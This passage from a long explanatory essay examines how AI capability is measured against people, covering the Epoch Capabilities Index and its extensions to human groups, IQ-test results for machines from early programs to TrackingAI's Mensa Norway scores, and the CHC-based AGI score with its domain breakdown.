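The 64 per cent figure can't support that conclusion because it comes from only four models. Even with seven models and four benchmarks, unrelated scores produce a first component that explains 64 per cent or more of the variance about one time in twenty, and smaller samples make such a result more likely. Krakauer accepts that the last period is too small to test.

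The fall from 92 to 77 per cent is better evidence, but he doesn't rule out a more ordinary explanation. Average scores on the five benchmarks rose from 59 to 80 per cent between those two periods. When most models do well, their scores differ less, luck accounts for more of the remaining difference, and correlations shrink. Similarly, height predicts success at basketball much better in the general population than among professionals, who are nearly all tall.

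He also reports signs of a trade-off, in which a model that gains in one skill loses in another. After he removed the first component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations became negative, and the average was −0.24. But the weights in that component were almost equal, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average score. The five remainders then have to sum to about zero, and if they vary equally, their correlations must average about −0.25 whether or not there is a trade-off. The two pairs that stayed clearly positive are more informative: competition mathematics with PhD-level science, and school arithmetic with programming. They suggest some grouping of skills beneath the general factor, though no second factor passed his statistical test.

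### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

If one number summarises models reasonably well, it is worth tracking over time. The best-known attempt to do this is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research institute Epoch AI publishes using the method of Ho and colleagues. The method adapts item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams in which different people answer different questions.

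The theory assumes that the chance of a correct answer rises along an S-shaped curve as ability increases relative to the question's difficulty. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) shows how to carry the idea over to AI, with systems in place of people and tasks in place of questions. Ho and colleagues apply it to whole benchmarks:

predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is a slope that sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent.

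In their results, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The pronoun test WinoGrande has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The table also includes an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3.

| Model | Predicted score on WinoGrande | Predicted score on the invented benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 61% |

The same difference in capability produces a gap of 10 points on the easy benchmark and 55 on the hard one. The formula can also be used to work out a model's capability from its score. A model that scores 50 per cent on the invented benchmark must have a capability of 2.5, so it should score about 92 per cent on WinoGrande, even if nobody has given it that test.

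Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated them all together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. A computer starts with every capability and difficulty at zero and adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. This method requires overlap between the sets of benchmarks used to test different models. Only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score, but enough models had been tested on both older and newer benchmarks to link them.

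The benchmark scores don't fully determine the scale. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Two values therefore have to be set by convention. The paper fixes the difficulty and slope of WinoGrande, whereas the published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, these index values don't mean that GPT-5 is 15 per cent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

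An index value is hard to interpret without the corresponding test scores. In Epoch AI's data, a version of GPT-5 mini with a value of 142 scored 78 per cent on a mock American mathematics competition and 19 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. A version of GPT-5 nano with a value of 139 scored 8 per cent on FrontierMath.

Hernández-Orallo calls the index a standard application of item response theory, but the index departs from the theory by using each benchmark's average score instead of the answers to individual questions. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. Capability is also defined only by the chosen formula. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation, warns that readers can misinterpret such results if they equate this kind of ability with accuracy.

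The formula gives each model a single capability score, so its predictions are off when a model is better at some kinds of task than others. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly the same data in which two components explained most of the variation. The larger component roughly matched their capability score, and the other separated models with Claude's pattern of strengths and weaknesses from the rest.

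### The rise since 2023

The table shows some of the models that have led the index, with 90 per cent intervals where available. Epoch AI refits the index as new results come in, so values can differ slightly between editions.

| Model | Released | Index | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
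| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed by definition |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5 to 158.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | |

The leading score rose by about 7 points a year from GPT-4 to o1-mini and about 15 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024 and estimates that progress sped up by 90 per cent. It notes that this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason step by step.

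It is harder to show that machine abilities are improving faster than before than to show that they are improving. Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data that contained none, and it wrongly detected one 38 per cent of the time on average. The acceleration they reported in real data is more convincing now than when they first reported it, because the faster pace has lasted for two years.

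It also depends on treating the index as an interval scale. Epoch AI claims that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But the formula guarantees only that equal steps in capability multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares this with IQ, where going from 85 to 100 needn't be the same increase in ability as going from 115 to 130.

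The essay adds that researchers design benchmarks with current models in mind. If they have written more tests of the skills that are improving fastest, such as mathematics and programming, the index will rise faster even if progress elsewhere has not sped up. This possibility weakens the evidence for an acceleration but gives little reason to doubt that models have improved a great deal since GPT-4.

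### Placing people on the index

The index was built without human test-takers, and both of its fixed points are models. The rise from 125.8 to 167 therefore measures how much machines have improved, but not the gap between them and people at the start or now.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, tried to fill in the missing positions by entering groups of people into the calculation as if they were models. Its *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* uses a scale similar to the original. GPT-5, the strongest model in the paper's data, has a capability of 2.81 on this scale.

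| Human group | Capability | When the leading models reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Specialist | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Panel of specialists | 2.97 | no date given |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

These positions come from a calculation that excludes eight of the 38 benchmarks because people find them easy and machines have found them hard. With those benchmarks included, the average person ranks as more capable than the specialist. Such results are hard to avoid because the formula predicts that whoever is more capable will score higher on every benchmark. Ordinary people have beaten models at visual puzzles and lost to them on PhD-level science, and no single position for the average person can reproduce both results. Excluding the eight benchmarks gives a sensible order, but it also removes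 the tests on which people had the largest lead, so the table applies to technical and scientific questions, not to general ability.

The human data are also very thin, with two to four scores for most groups. The top performer's position is based on two results, one from a mathematician with three International Mathematical Olympiad gold medals and the other from the best player on a geographical guessing benchmark. The lab had two scores for specialists on the same science benchmark, 70 and 81 per cent. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, that difference alone would shift the specialists' position by about 0.3 units, or roughly seven months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues measured.

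The lab's next version, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), rates every model and human group on four abilities instead of one. A strong ability can make up for a weak one, to an extent that varies by benchmark. The researchers ran the calculation ten times. Six runs produced one set of human positions and four produced another, and the two sets fitted the scores equally well.

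| Ability | Leading models in late August 2026, six runs | The other four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group | The same |
| Abstract puzzles ("fluid intelligence") | Probably above the average person, below specialists | Below the average person |
| Long practical tasks ("agentic capabilities") | About level with skilled generalists | Close to passing every group |
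| Older question-answering tests | No current model tested | No current model tested |

The result for science is the firmest, with an 85 to 95 per cent probability that models have passed each human group. The researchers think this result reflects broad recall more than the ability to do science. For abstract puzzles, the data are consistent with machines being either above or below the average person.

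Only 6 per cent of the possible scores exist, so the researchers had to add assumptions to get a stable result. They assumed that specialists are at least as good as generalists at everything, which is plausible but not something they measured. They also assumed that each new model improves on its predecessor unless the scores indicate otherwise. This is a reasonable way to fill gaps in the data, but it means that some of the estimated progress comes from the assumption.

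Collecting more human scores would do more to fix this than improving the formula. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab had no results for average people on hard benchmarks and few for specialists on easy ones, and it asks researchers to collect both.

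## IQ tests given to machines

An IQ test seems to supply the human baseline that the Epoch Capabilities Index lacks, because its publisher tests a large sample of people before scoring anyone else. A machine that takes the test gets a score on a familiar scale, and news reports now credit AI systems with IQs of 130 or more. What such a score shows about the gap depends on how publishers convert correct answers into an IQ.

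### From correct answers to an IQ

Psychologists originally divided a child's "mental age" by the child's real age and multiplied by 100. A 12-year-old who did as well as a typical 14-year-old had an IQ of 117. This doesn't work for adults, because a typical 60-year-old doesn't solve twice as many problems as a typical 30-year-old. Publishers of modern tests use a person's rank instead:

1. They give the test to a norm sample, a group chosen to represent people of a certain age.
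2. For each number of correct answers, they work out what share of the sample did worse.
3. They find the point on a bell curve that has the same share below it, and measure its distance from the average in standard deviations. Call this distance *z*.
4. The IQ is 100 + 15 × *z*.

Suppose someone answers 25 of 35 questions correctly and 90 per cent of the sample did worse. That corresponds to a *z* of 1.28, so the IQ is 100 + 15 × 1.28 = 119.

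| IQ | Standard deviations above average | People who score higher |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50% |
| 115 | 1 | 16% |
| 130 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 136 | 2.4 | 0.8% |
| 145 | 3 | 0.13% |

Someone whose IQ rises from 100 to 115 overtakes about a third of the population, while someone whose IQ rises from 130 to 145 overtakes about 2 per cent. Both gain 15 points, but the way IQ is calculated doesn't make these equal gains in ability. Ratios mean even less, and an IQ of 140 doesn't represent twice the ability of an IQ of 70, because the average of 100 and the standard deviation of 15 are conventions. If publishers had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, people who now score 140 and 70 would score 767 and 300, and the ratio would be about two and a half.

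An IQ also depends on who was in the norm sample. When publishers update their norms to keep up with the Flynn effect, children who score near 70 lose nearly 6 points on average, according to Science News' *IQ Yo-Yo*. Some of them fall below the cutoff psychologists use in diagnosing intellectual disability, even though the children themselves haven't changed.

IQ norms become unreliable at the top of the scale because so few people score there. A norm sample of 2,000 contains about three people with an IQ above 145. IQ also ranks test-takers against other people, so it can't measure ability beyond that of the best person in the sample. Once a machine answers every question correctly, its IQ can't rise however much it improves.

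### Programs written to pass the tests

In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that answered geometric questions from intelligence tests of the form "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these figures?" The program received a description of each drawing, identified what would turn A into B, and searched for the candidate that a similar change would produce from C. Bringsjord and Schimanski, in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, recall that it was once the largest program written in Lisp, then the main language of AI research. They wanted the field to return to the idea and define its goal as building systems that score well on established tests, though they expected readers to find this definition "preposterously narrow".

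Sanghi and Dowe, two researchers at Monash University, showed in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (2003) that a program of about 960 lines could reach an average IQ. It mainly handled two kinds of question. For a series such as 7, 10, 13, 16, it checked whether the numbers fitted one of a few common patterns, such as adding or multiplying by a constant. For a word puzzle such as "wi..nt", it searched a word list for two letters that finish the first word and start the second, such as "re", which makes "wire" and "rent".

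The program's average score over 12 tests was 96.

| Test | Program's IQ |
|---|---|
| Eight tests from a book by the psychologist Hans Eysenck | 95 to 112.5 |
| A.C.E. I.Q. Test | 108 |
| Testedich.de | 84 |
| A test from Norway | 60 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 |

Sanghi and Dowe rewrote most of the questions in a form the program could read, so "wi..nt" became "2-wi-nt". When it couldn't take a question, such as one based on pictures, they gave it the average mark for a random guess, which was a sixth of a point if there were six options. A person therefore did much of the reading, which an IQ test normally leaves to the examinee. Even with this help, nobody would call the program nearly as intelligent as an average adult. It did well on tests of number patterns and badly on tests of general knowledge and language, and it could do nothing else.

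Other programs did better on a narrower range of questions. Gizmag reported in the early 2010s that Claes Strannegård, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, had written a program with an IQ of 150 on non-verbal items, including number series. Good test designers exclude series that depend on knowledge, such as 2, 7, 1, 8, which continues with 2 only for someone who recognises the digits of the mathematical constant *e*. The program's reported IQ was higher than that of any language model in the 2026 rankings described below, which is a good reason not to compare machines by IQs from different tests.

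### Detterman's challenge

In February 2011 IBM's Watson computer beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Douglas Detterman, who edited the journal *Intelligence*, responded with *A challenge to Watson* (2011), in which he offered AI researchers a new set of tests, assembled by experts on human intelligence, that would give a computer an actual IQ. At the easier level, programmers could add data and methods for organising it after learning what the tests involved. At the harder level, they had to supply every method beforehand, and only a computer that passed this level could count as truly intelligent.

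The harder level would have excluded much of the preparation that made earlier programs successful. Still, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, thought the challenge would fail. They had no doubt that Detterman's colleagues could find tests that average people pass and the 960-line program fails, but expected that programmers would then improve the program and the psychologists would have to find new tests, year after year. Websites use the same kind of test when they ask visitors to read distorted letters to prove they are human. Such a puzzle separates people from the machines of its day, but it doesn't test intelligence, since people read the letters almost without thinking.

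Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also argued that the statistics behind IQ tests don't apply to machines. Publishers measure how hard a question is by how many people get it wrong. For machines, the result would depend on which machines somebody chose to test, and a programmer can write one that solves the hard questions and fails the easy ones. The same problem applies to measuring how well each task reflects the general factor of intelligence. Completing a series reflects it strongly in people, but a student's program could do this and scored slightly better than people on Hernández-Orallo's C-test. He and Dowe concluded that a test for machines should assume much less about whoever takes it and work for people and animals too.

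### Children's tests and voice assistants

MIT Technology Review's *IQ test result* (2015) describes an experiment in which ConceptNet, a system built on a database of everyday facts, matched the score of a four-year-old. Publishers write separate tests and collect separate norms for different ages, so "average for a four-year-old" means average only among four-year-olds. The same answers would earn a lower IQ against the norms for older children. An IQ from such an experiment should therefore be reported with the age group used.

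The Chinese researchers Feng Liu and Yong Shi rated search engines and voice assistants on an IQ-like scale. *The Next AI Question* (2017), a blog post, quotes a report that Google Assistant was among the most intelligent programs they tested and Apple's Siri came last. Because the researchers devised the scale themselves, their ratings can rank assistants but don't show where any of them would stand in the norm sample of an ordinary IQ test. The post questions the need for an IQ when the percentage of tasks a program completes would do. That seems right for ranking assistants, since an IQ adds something only if it connects the machine's performance to people's.

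### TrackingAI and the Mensa Norway test

Language models removed the need to rewrite the questions for each program. In Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here’s What I Discovered*, the writer pasted exact questions from the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale into ChatGPT without any preparation. The edition used has six verbal and five non-verbal subtests. Some of the non-verbal subtests require handling objects such as coloured blocks, so a chatbot that only reads and writes can't get a full IQ score.

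The most widely reported scores since then come from TrackingAI, a website run by the journalist Maxim Lott. It uses Mensa Norway's *IQ Test*, a free online test of 35 visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a three-by-three grid with one empty box, and the examinee chooses which of six shapes completes the pattern. People have 25 minutes and lose no points for wrong answers. Reported scores range from 85 to 145. Mensa Norway says the test gives an indication of general cognitive ability but does not replace a professional test.

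In early 2024, Maxim Lott noticed that ChatGPT-4 sometimes reasoned correctly about a puzzle but misread the picture, so he described every puzzle in words, precisely enough that a clever blind person could in theory draw it. His *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024) reports that with these descriptions ChatGPT-4 averaged 13 correct answers over two attempts, which corresponds to an IQ of 85. Claude 3, released while Lott was writing the post, became the first model to score above 100.

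The test doesn't report scores below 85, so Lott extended the scale downwards by 3 IQ points per question, the rate he observed near the bottom. Random guessing gets about 5.8 of the 35 questions right, 7.2 fewer than ChatGPT-4. That gives an IQ of 85 − 3 × 7.2, or about 63.5, so a model can score in the sixties without solving anything.

The written descriptions give the models information that people have to work out from the pictures. Someone looking at a grid has to notice that, say, the triangles rotate while the dots stay still. A description already identifies the triangles and the dots and states where each one is. But most people would find 35 long descriptions harder to follow than 35 pictures. The test's norms come from people who saw the pictures, so they don't show how rare a given score would be among people who read only Lott's descriptions.

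The puzzles are also public, so models may have seen them in training, a problem known as contamination. In 2024 OpenAI's o1 answered 25 of the 35 correctly, and The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reports that Lott then created new questions and kept them off the internet. On these, o1 still did much better than other models. TrackingAI has since published results for both the public test and an unpublished offline one. The table gives leading scores that news outlets have reported from its data.

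| Date | Public test | Offline test |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 136 (o3) | 116 (o3) |
| June 2025 | 135 (o3) | |
| April 2026 | 145 (Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and GPT-5.4 Pro) | |
| July 2026 | | 136 (GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra) |

The April 2025 figures are from CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*, and the June score is from Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025). *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026), in the Croatian technology magazine Bug, gives 135 as the best score of 2025, but Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* gives 147 for GPT-5.2 Pro, released that December. The Mensa Norway test doesn't report scores as high as 147, so either somebody extended the scale or the figure is wrong. The July 2026 result is from *AI智商天花板再刷新* (2026), on the Taiwanese news site ETtoday, which puts Claude Fable 5 next at 130.

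Small differences between these scores mean little. If a model gets 28 of 35 puzzles right and we treat the puzzles as a random draw from a larger pool, its score has a standard error of about 2.4 puzzles, or roughly 7 IQ points at Lott's rate. TAO Daily reports that the published score for o3 was an average over seven runs. Averaging reduces the effect of chance on the model's answers, but not on which puzzles are in the test. At the same rate, o3's 8-point lead over Claude-4 Sonnet in June 2025 was about three puzzles.

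When a model refuses to answer, TrackingAI may ask the same question up to ten times and then score the latest answer, according to Bug. This is less generous than allowing ten attempts at the puzzle, because TrackingAI doesn't pick the best answer. The score therefore measures how well a model reasons when it does answer, which is sensible for comparing ability but can hide how often a user would get no answer.

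### One model with two IQs

Models that can read images take both the original test and the version in words. Money.bg (2026), a Bulgarian news site, gives these results for the public test.

| Model | Puzzles in words | Puzzles as images |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 145 | 133 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 141 | 132 |
| GPT-5.3 | 136 | below 100 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 133 | 139 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 130 | below 100 |
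| GPT-5.4 Pro | 73 | 145 |

GPT-5.4 Pro scores higher than all but about one person in 700 when the puzzles are given as images, but only 73 when they are given in words. About 96 per cent of people would score higher than 73, which is only about three correct answers above random guessing. Since the model can solve nearly every puzzle from the pictures, the low score is probably due to a fault in how it received the questions or gave its answers, rather than a failure to understand the patterns. Money.bg also reports a public score of 73 for GPT-5.5 Pro, alongside 130 on the offline test. The two scores of 73 may belong to the same model under different names, but either way the public result is a poor guide to what the model can do.

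Claude Opus 4.6 shows the opposite pattern, scoring at least 30 points lower with images than with text. This fits Lott's original observation that a model can reason well but interpret images poorly. According to Voronoi, the top ten entries on the public test in 2025 were all text-only, whereas an image version shared first place in April 2026. Some developers have evidently improved their models' vision considerably. The difference between versions still complicates measuring the gap, because Claude Opus 4.6 scores well above the average person with text and below the average person with images.

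### Estimating an IQ from benchmarks

Ryan Shea's website AI IQ estimates models' IQs from their results on 12 existing benchmarks rather than from an IQ test. It groups the results into abstract reasoning, mathematics, programming and academic knowledge. The benchmarks include Chollet's ARC puzzles, FrontierMath and SWE-Bench, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software. *AI benchmarking site maps LLMs on a human IQ scale* explains that Shea designed the curves that convert each score into an estimated IQ. He also lowered the maximum IQ that a model can get from benchmarks that are easy to manipulate or too familiar to current models. The overall IQ is the average of the four groups.

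VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (May 2026) reported that the AI IQ site put GPT-5.5 at about 136, Claude Opus 4.7 at 132 and GPT-5.4 at 131, and that the results were already dividing people in the technology industry. A true IQ is a rank within a norm sample, so a score of 136 means that about 0.8 per cent of the sample scored higher. AI IQ's main weakness is that its scores come instead from curves that one person, Shea, drew. Steeper curves could have given GPT-5.5 an IQ of 150 from the same benchmark results, without changing the models' order.

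Collecting human scores wouldn't fully solve this. Almost everybody would score zero on the FrontierMath benchmark, so even a large norm sample couldn't distinguish people with an IQ of 100 from people with an IQ of 130.

The way the site handles missing results makes it harder to use for tracking progress. A model needs scores in at least two of the four groups, and the site deliberately lowers its IQ for missing benchmarks. This prevents developers from gaining by publishing only their best results, but it also means that a model's IQ can rise when someone runs another test on it, even if the model has not changed. VentureBeat describes the leading models as closer together than ever, and some of that closeness could also come from the lower maximums that Shea applies to certain benchmarks.

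### Whether the score means the same for a machine

If an IQ score only showed how well a machine solves grid puzzles, few people would care about it. They care because they take the score as evidence of other abilities, and this inference needs three premises:

- People who do well on IQ tests tend to do well on other mental tasks.
- The machine has done as well on the test as a person with the IQ it received.
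- The link between the test and other tasks is the same in machines as in people.

If all three hold, we can predict the machine's performance elsewhere from its IQ.

There is strong evidence that people's scores on different mental tests are correlated, which is the pattern the general factor describes. But one score predicts another less well than many people assume. If scores on grid puzzles and a vocabulary test have a correlation of 0.5, someone with an IQ of 136 on the puzzles (2.4 standard deviations above average) would be expected to score about 118 on the vocabulary test, scaled in the same way (1.2 standard deviations above average).

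Whether the machine has matched a person with the same IQ is less certain, because it may have received the puzzles in words or seen them during training. In April 2025, o3 scored 20 points lower on an offline test than on a public one. It may have seen the public puzzles during training, or the offline test may be harder or have stricter norms. Giving both tests to the same group of people would help distinguish these explanations. If their average was also 20 points lower on the offline test, o3's lower score there would not be evidence that it had seen the public puzzles.

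People's IQ scores are linked to how well they do other tasks, but Sanghi and Dowe's program shows that this link can fail badly in machines. The program had an average IQ score of 96 but couldn't hold a conversation, follow a recipe or learn a job, all of which a person with that score can usually do. Sanghi and Dowe suggest that IQ tests are easy to automate partly because the examiner asks a fixed list of questions, whatever the earlier answers were. In a conversation, a good questioner can follow up on a weak answer, and a program that recognises only certain kinds of question will soon be unable to reply.

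Unlike the 960-line program, language models weren't written for the tests. A language model that solves grid puzzles can also translate a letter and write software, and Ilić and Gignac found that models that score higher on one test tend to score higher on others. The scores are therefore more informative about language models than about the program. But a correlation among models doesn't show that a model with an IQ of 130 can do what a person with an IQ of 130 can.

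An invented example shows why. Suppose researchers give people and models a practical task, such as planning a journey with several constraints.

| IQ | Success rate of people | Success rate of models |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 10% |
| 115 | 65% | 25% |
| 130 | 80% | 40% |

Among both people and models, each additional 15 points of IQ go with another 15 percentage points of success, so IQ predicts performance equally well within each group. Yet predicting a model's success from the human results would always overestimate it by 40 percentage points. To rule out such an error, researchers would have to give people and models the same IQ test and the same set of other tasks, and check that those with equal IQs do equally well. They would also have to keep repeating the check because, as Dowe and Hernández-Orallo note, the population of machines changes quickly.

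A low score can also mislead. Besold and Hernández-Orallo examine the assumptions that a program with human-level intelligence could solve the problems on human tests, and that a program that solves them has human-level intelligence. GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 73 is a good reason to doubt that failing a human test shows a general lack of ability.

### What a fixed private test can record

Despite these objections, researchers can still use an IQ test to compare machines. If the questions stay the same and remain private, a model that answers more of them correctly than its predecessor is better at solving them. This comparison requires no norms and no assumption about other abilities. On TrackingAI's offline test, the best reported score rose from 116 in April 2025 to 136 in July 2026. If the questions didn't change between those dates, this is good evidence of progress at abstract puzzles, and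 better evidence than the rise on the public test.

Keeping a test private is difficult because the models run on their developers' computers, so TrackingAI has to send each question to the company whose model it is testing. The company could store the questions and use them in training, even unintentionally, and this risk grows the longer the same test is used. Replacing the questions removes the risk at first, but the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones unless researchers give some models both sets.

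If the norms are sound, o3's offline score of 116 was already above the median person's, so the later rise in offline scores shows a growing lead on this kind of puzzle rather than a narrowing gap. It can't show whether models are catching up on tasks where they still do worse than people.

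## Testing machines on the full range of human abilities

A machine's IQ on grid puzzles doesn't show how well it would perform on everything else people can do. To test the rest, researchers need a list of human mental abilities. Psychologists have spent about a century compiling one. The best-established version is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after three of those psychologists.

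Raymond Cattell divided general intelligence into fluid ability, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallised ability, which comes from learning. His student John Horn added others, such as visual processing and speed. In 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test scores and described three levels of ability: the general factor at the top, about eight broad abilities under it, and dozens of narrow abilities under those.

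The theory groups skills that tend to be correlated across people. Suppose people who are good at rotating shapes in their heads are usually also good at tracing a route through a printed maze, and both skills are less closely linked to vocabulary. Rotation and mazes would then belong to one broad ability and vocabulary to another. Almost all the major IQ tests that psychologists give in person now follow this theory.

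### How the AGI score works

In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and 32 co-authors proposed a test for machines based on CHC theory in *A Definition of AGI*. The co-authors include Kevin McGrew, who helped to merge the work of Cattell, Horn and Carroll into that theory, and the sceptic Gary Marcus. The test covers ten domains of mental ability and excludes physical skills. Each domain is worth 10 per cent of the total, which is called the AGI score. A machine that scores 100 per cent matches a well-educated adult.

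| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Find the area of a rectangle inside a quarter-circle | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | Decide whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a can are mouldy | 0% | 7% |
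| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | Recall what the user discussed yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | 3% | 3% |
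| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each domain divides its ten points among narrower abilities. Reasoning, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for working out a rule from examples, 2 for understanding what other people know, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to feedback. GPT-5 lost 2 of the 4 points for working out rules and the point for adapting to feedback. The suggested test of adapting to feedback is a card-sorting game in which the player hears only "right" or "wrong" and has to infer how to sort the cards.

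Hendrycks and his co-authors describe the tasks but don't set fixed questions. An examiner decides by hand whether a system can do each task, using the best tests available at the time. A good result on an existing dataset is usually necessary but not sufficient. This method makes the exam hard to train for, but two examiners can give the same model different scores. Hendrycks and his co-authors scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 in the same paper, so comparing those two scores is probably fair. A score that someone else gives a model in 2027 will be harder to compare with them.

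The co-authors set the 100 per cent standard themselves, without testing a sample of well-educated adults. They concede that it describes someone who has mastered everything on the list. The mathematics section includes calculus and competition-style algebra, which many graduates have forgotten or never learned. A typical graduate would therefore score below 100 per cent, and a machine could match typical graduates before it got full marks. This does not affect GPT-5's gain, because the baseline is fixed.

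### A straight line to 2029

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so the score rose by 30 points in 29 months, or about 12 points a year. At that pace, it would rise the remaining 43 points by early 2029.

These two scores can't show that progress is steady, because any two points lie on a straight line. The breakdown of the 30-point gain gives further reason to doubt it. Twelve of the points came from vision, hearing and the parts of working memory that use images. GPT-4 had scored nothing on these because the co-authors judged that it could neither perceive images nor process sound. A developer can add a missing sense only once. Most of the other 18 points came from reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing, and GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing.

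Three domains didn't improve. Speed stayed at 3, retrieving memories at 4 and storing them at 0. Together they account for 23 of the 43 points still missing. If they never improved and every other domain reached its maximum, the total would be 77 per cent.

The trend line could also underestimate future scores. The hearing score rose from 0 to 6 between two models, and a company that solved memory storage could gain up to 10 points with a single release. *A Definition of AGI* makes no forecast from the trend, except that a score of 100 per cent is unlikely within the next year.

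As of August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Models have improved a good deal since GPT-5, with the leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rising by 17 points. GPT-5's score of 57 per cent therefore describes the state of the art in August 2025, and later models may have improved in different domains from those where GPT-5 did.

### Remembering yesterday

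GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories because a language model's parameters normally stay the same once training ends. Whatever a user tells it goes into the context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time, and is lost when the conversation ends unless the surrounding software has saved it. The exam tests recall of things that a person would still know the next day, such as the name of somebody they met, the ending of a draft novel, or a new format for balance sheets that the office agreed on this week.

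Developers work around the problem with what Hendrycks and his co-authors call "capability contortions". A programmer can load an entire codebase into a long context window, and a search tool can fetch facts that the model fails to recall accurately. The researchers object that long contexts are expensive, can overload the model's attention, and don't work for jobs that need weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters in response to new experiences.

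Better record-keeping can raise a model's score substantially. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 per cent when the software also preserved its reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. However, this memory lasts only within a single game, so it is closer to working memory than to remembering something from last week.

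*Are We Really Entering the AGI Era With GPT-6 Astra?*, a blog post by the software company Arbisoft, describes a feature that comes closer to long-term storage. In OpenAI's programming tool Codex, Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next and search its earlier messages. Without this feature, the software makes room by summarising earlier work, and the summary can omit a detail that matters later, such as why the first attempt at a fix failed. The feature was still experimental when Astra came out.

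It is debatable whether notes that an AI system saves and looks up later should earn credit as memory storage. A psychologist can take away a person's notebook before a memory test, but it is less clear which part of an AI system is the notebook. An examiner who only wants the right address back would give credit for the notes, while one who wants the model itself to learn would not, since looking up last week's mistake is different from having become better at the job. The AGI score could therefore rise by several points because the software changed or the examiner was more generous, with no change in how models learn.

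### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

The AGI score is a plain average, so full marks in mathematics can offset a zero in memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that this overstates how general the models are. He replaces the plain average with a family of averages that penalize weak domains to different degrees. Each one raises every domain score to a power *p*, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/*p*. Setting *p* to 1 gives the plain average, and smaller values of *p* give the lowest scores more influence.

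| *p* | Name | Scores of 90 and 10 | Scores of 50 and 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain average | 50 | 50 |
| 0 (as a limit) | Geometric mean | 30 | 50 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 18 | 50 |
| Towards −∞ | Lowest score | 10 | 50 |

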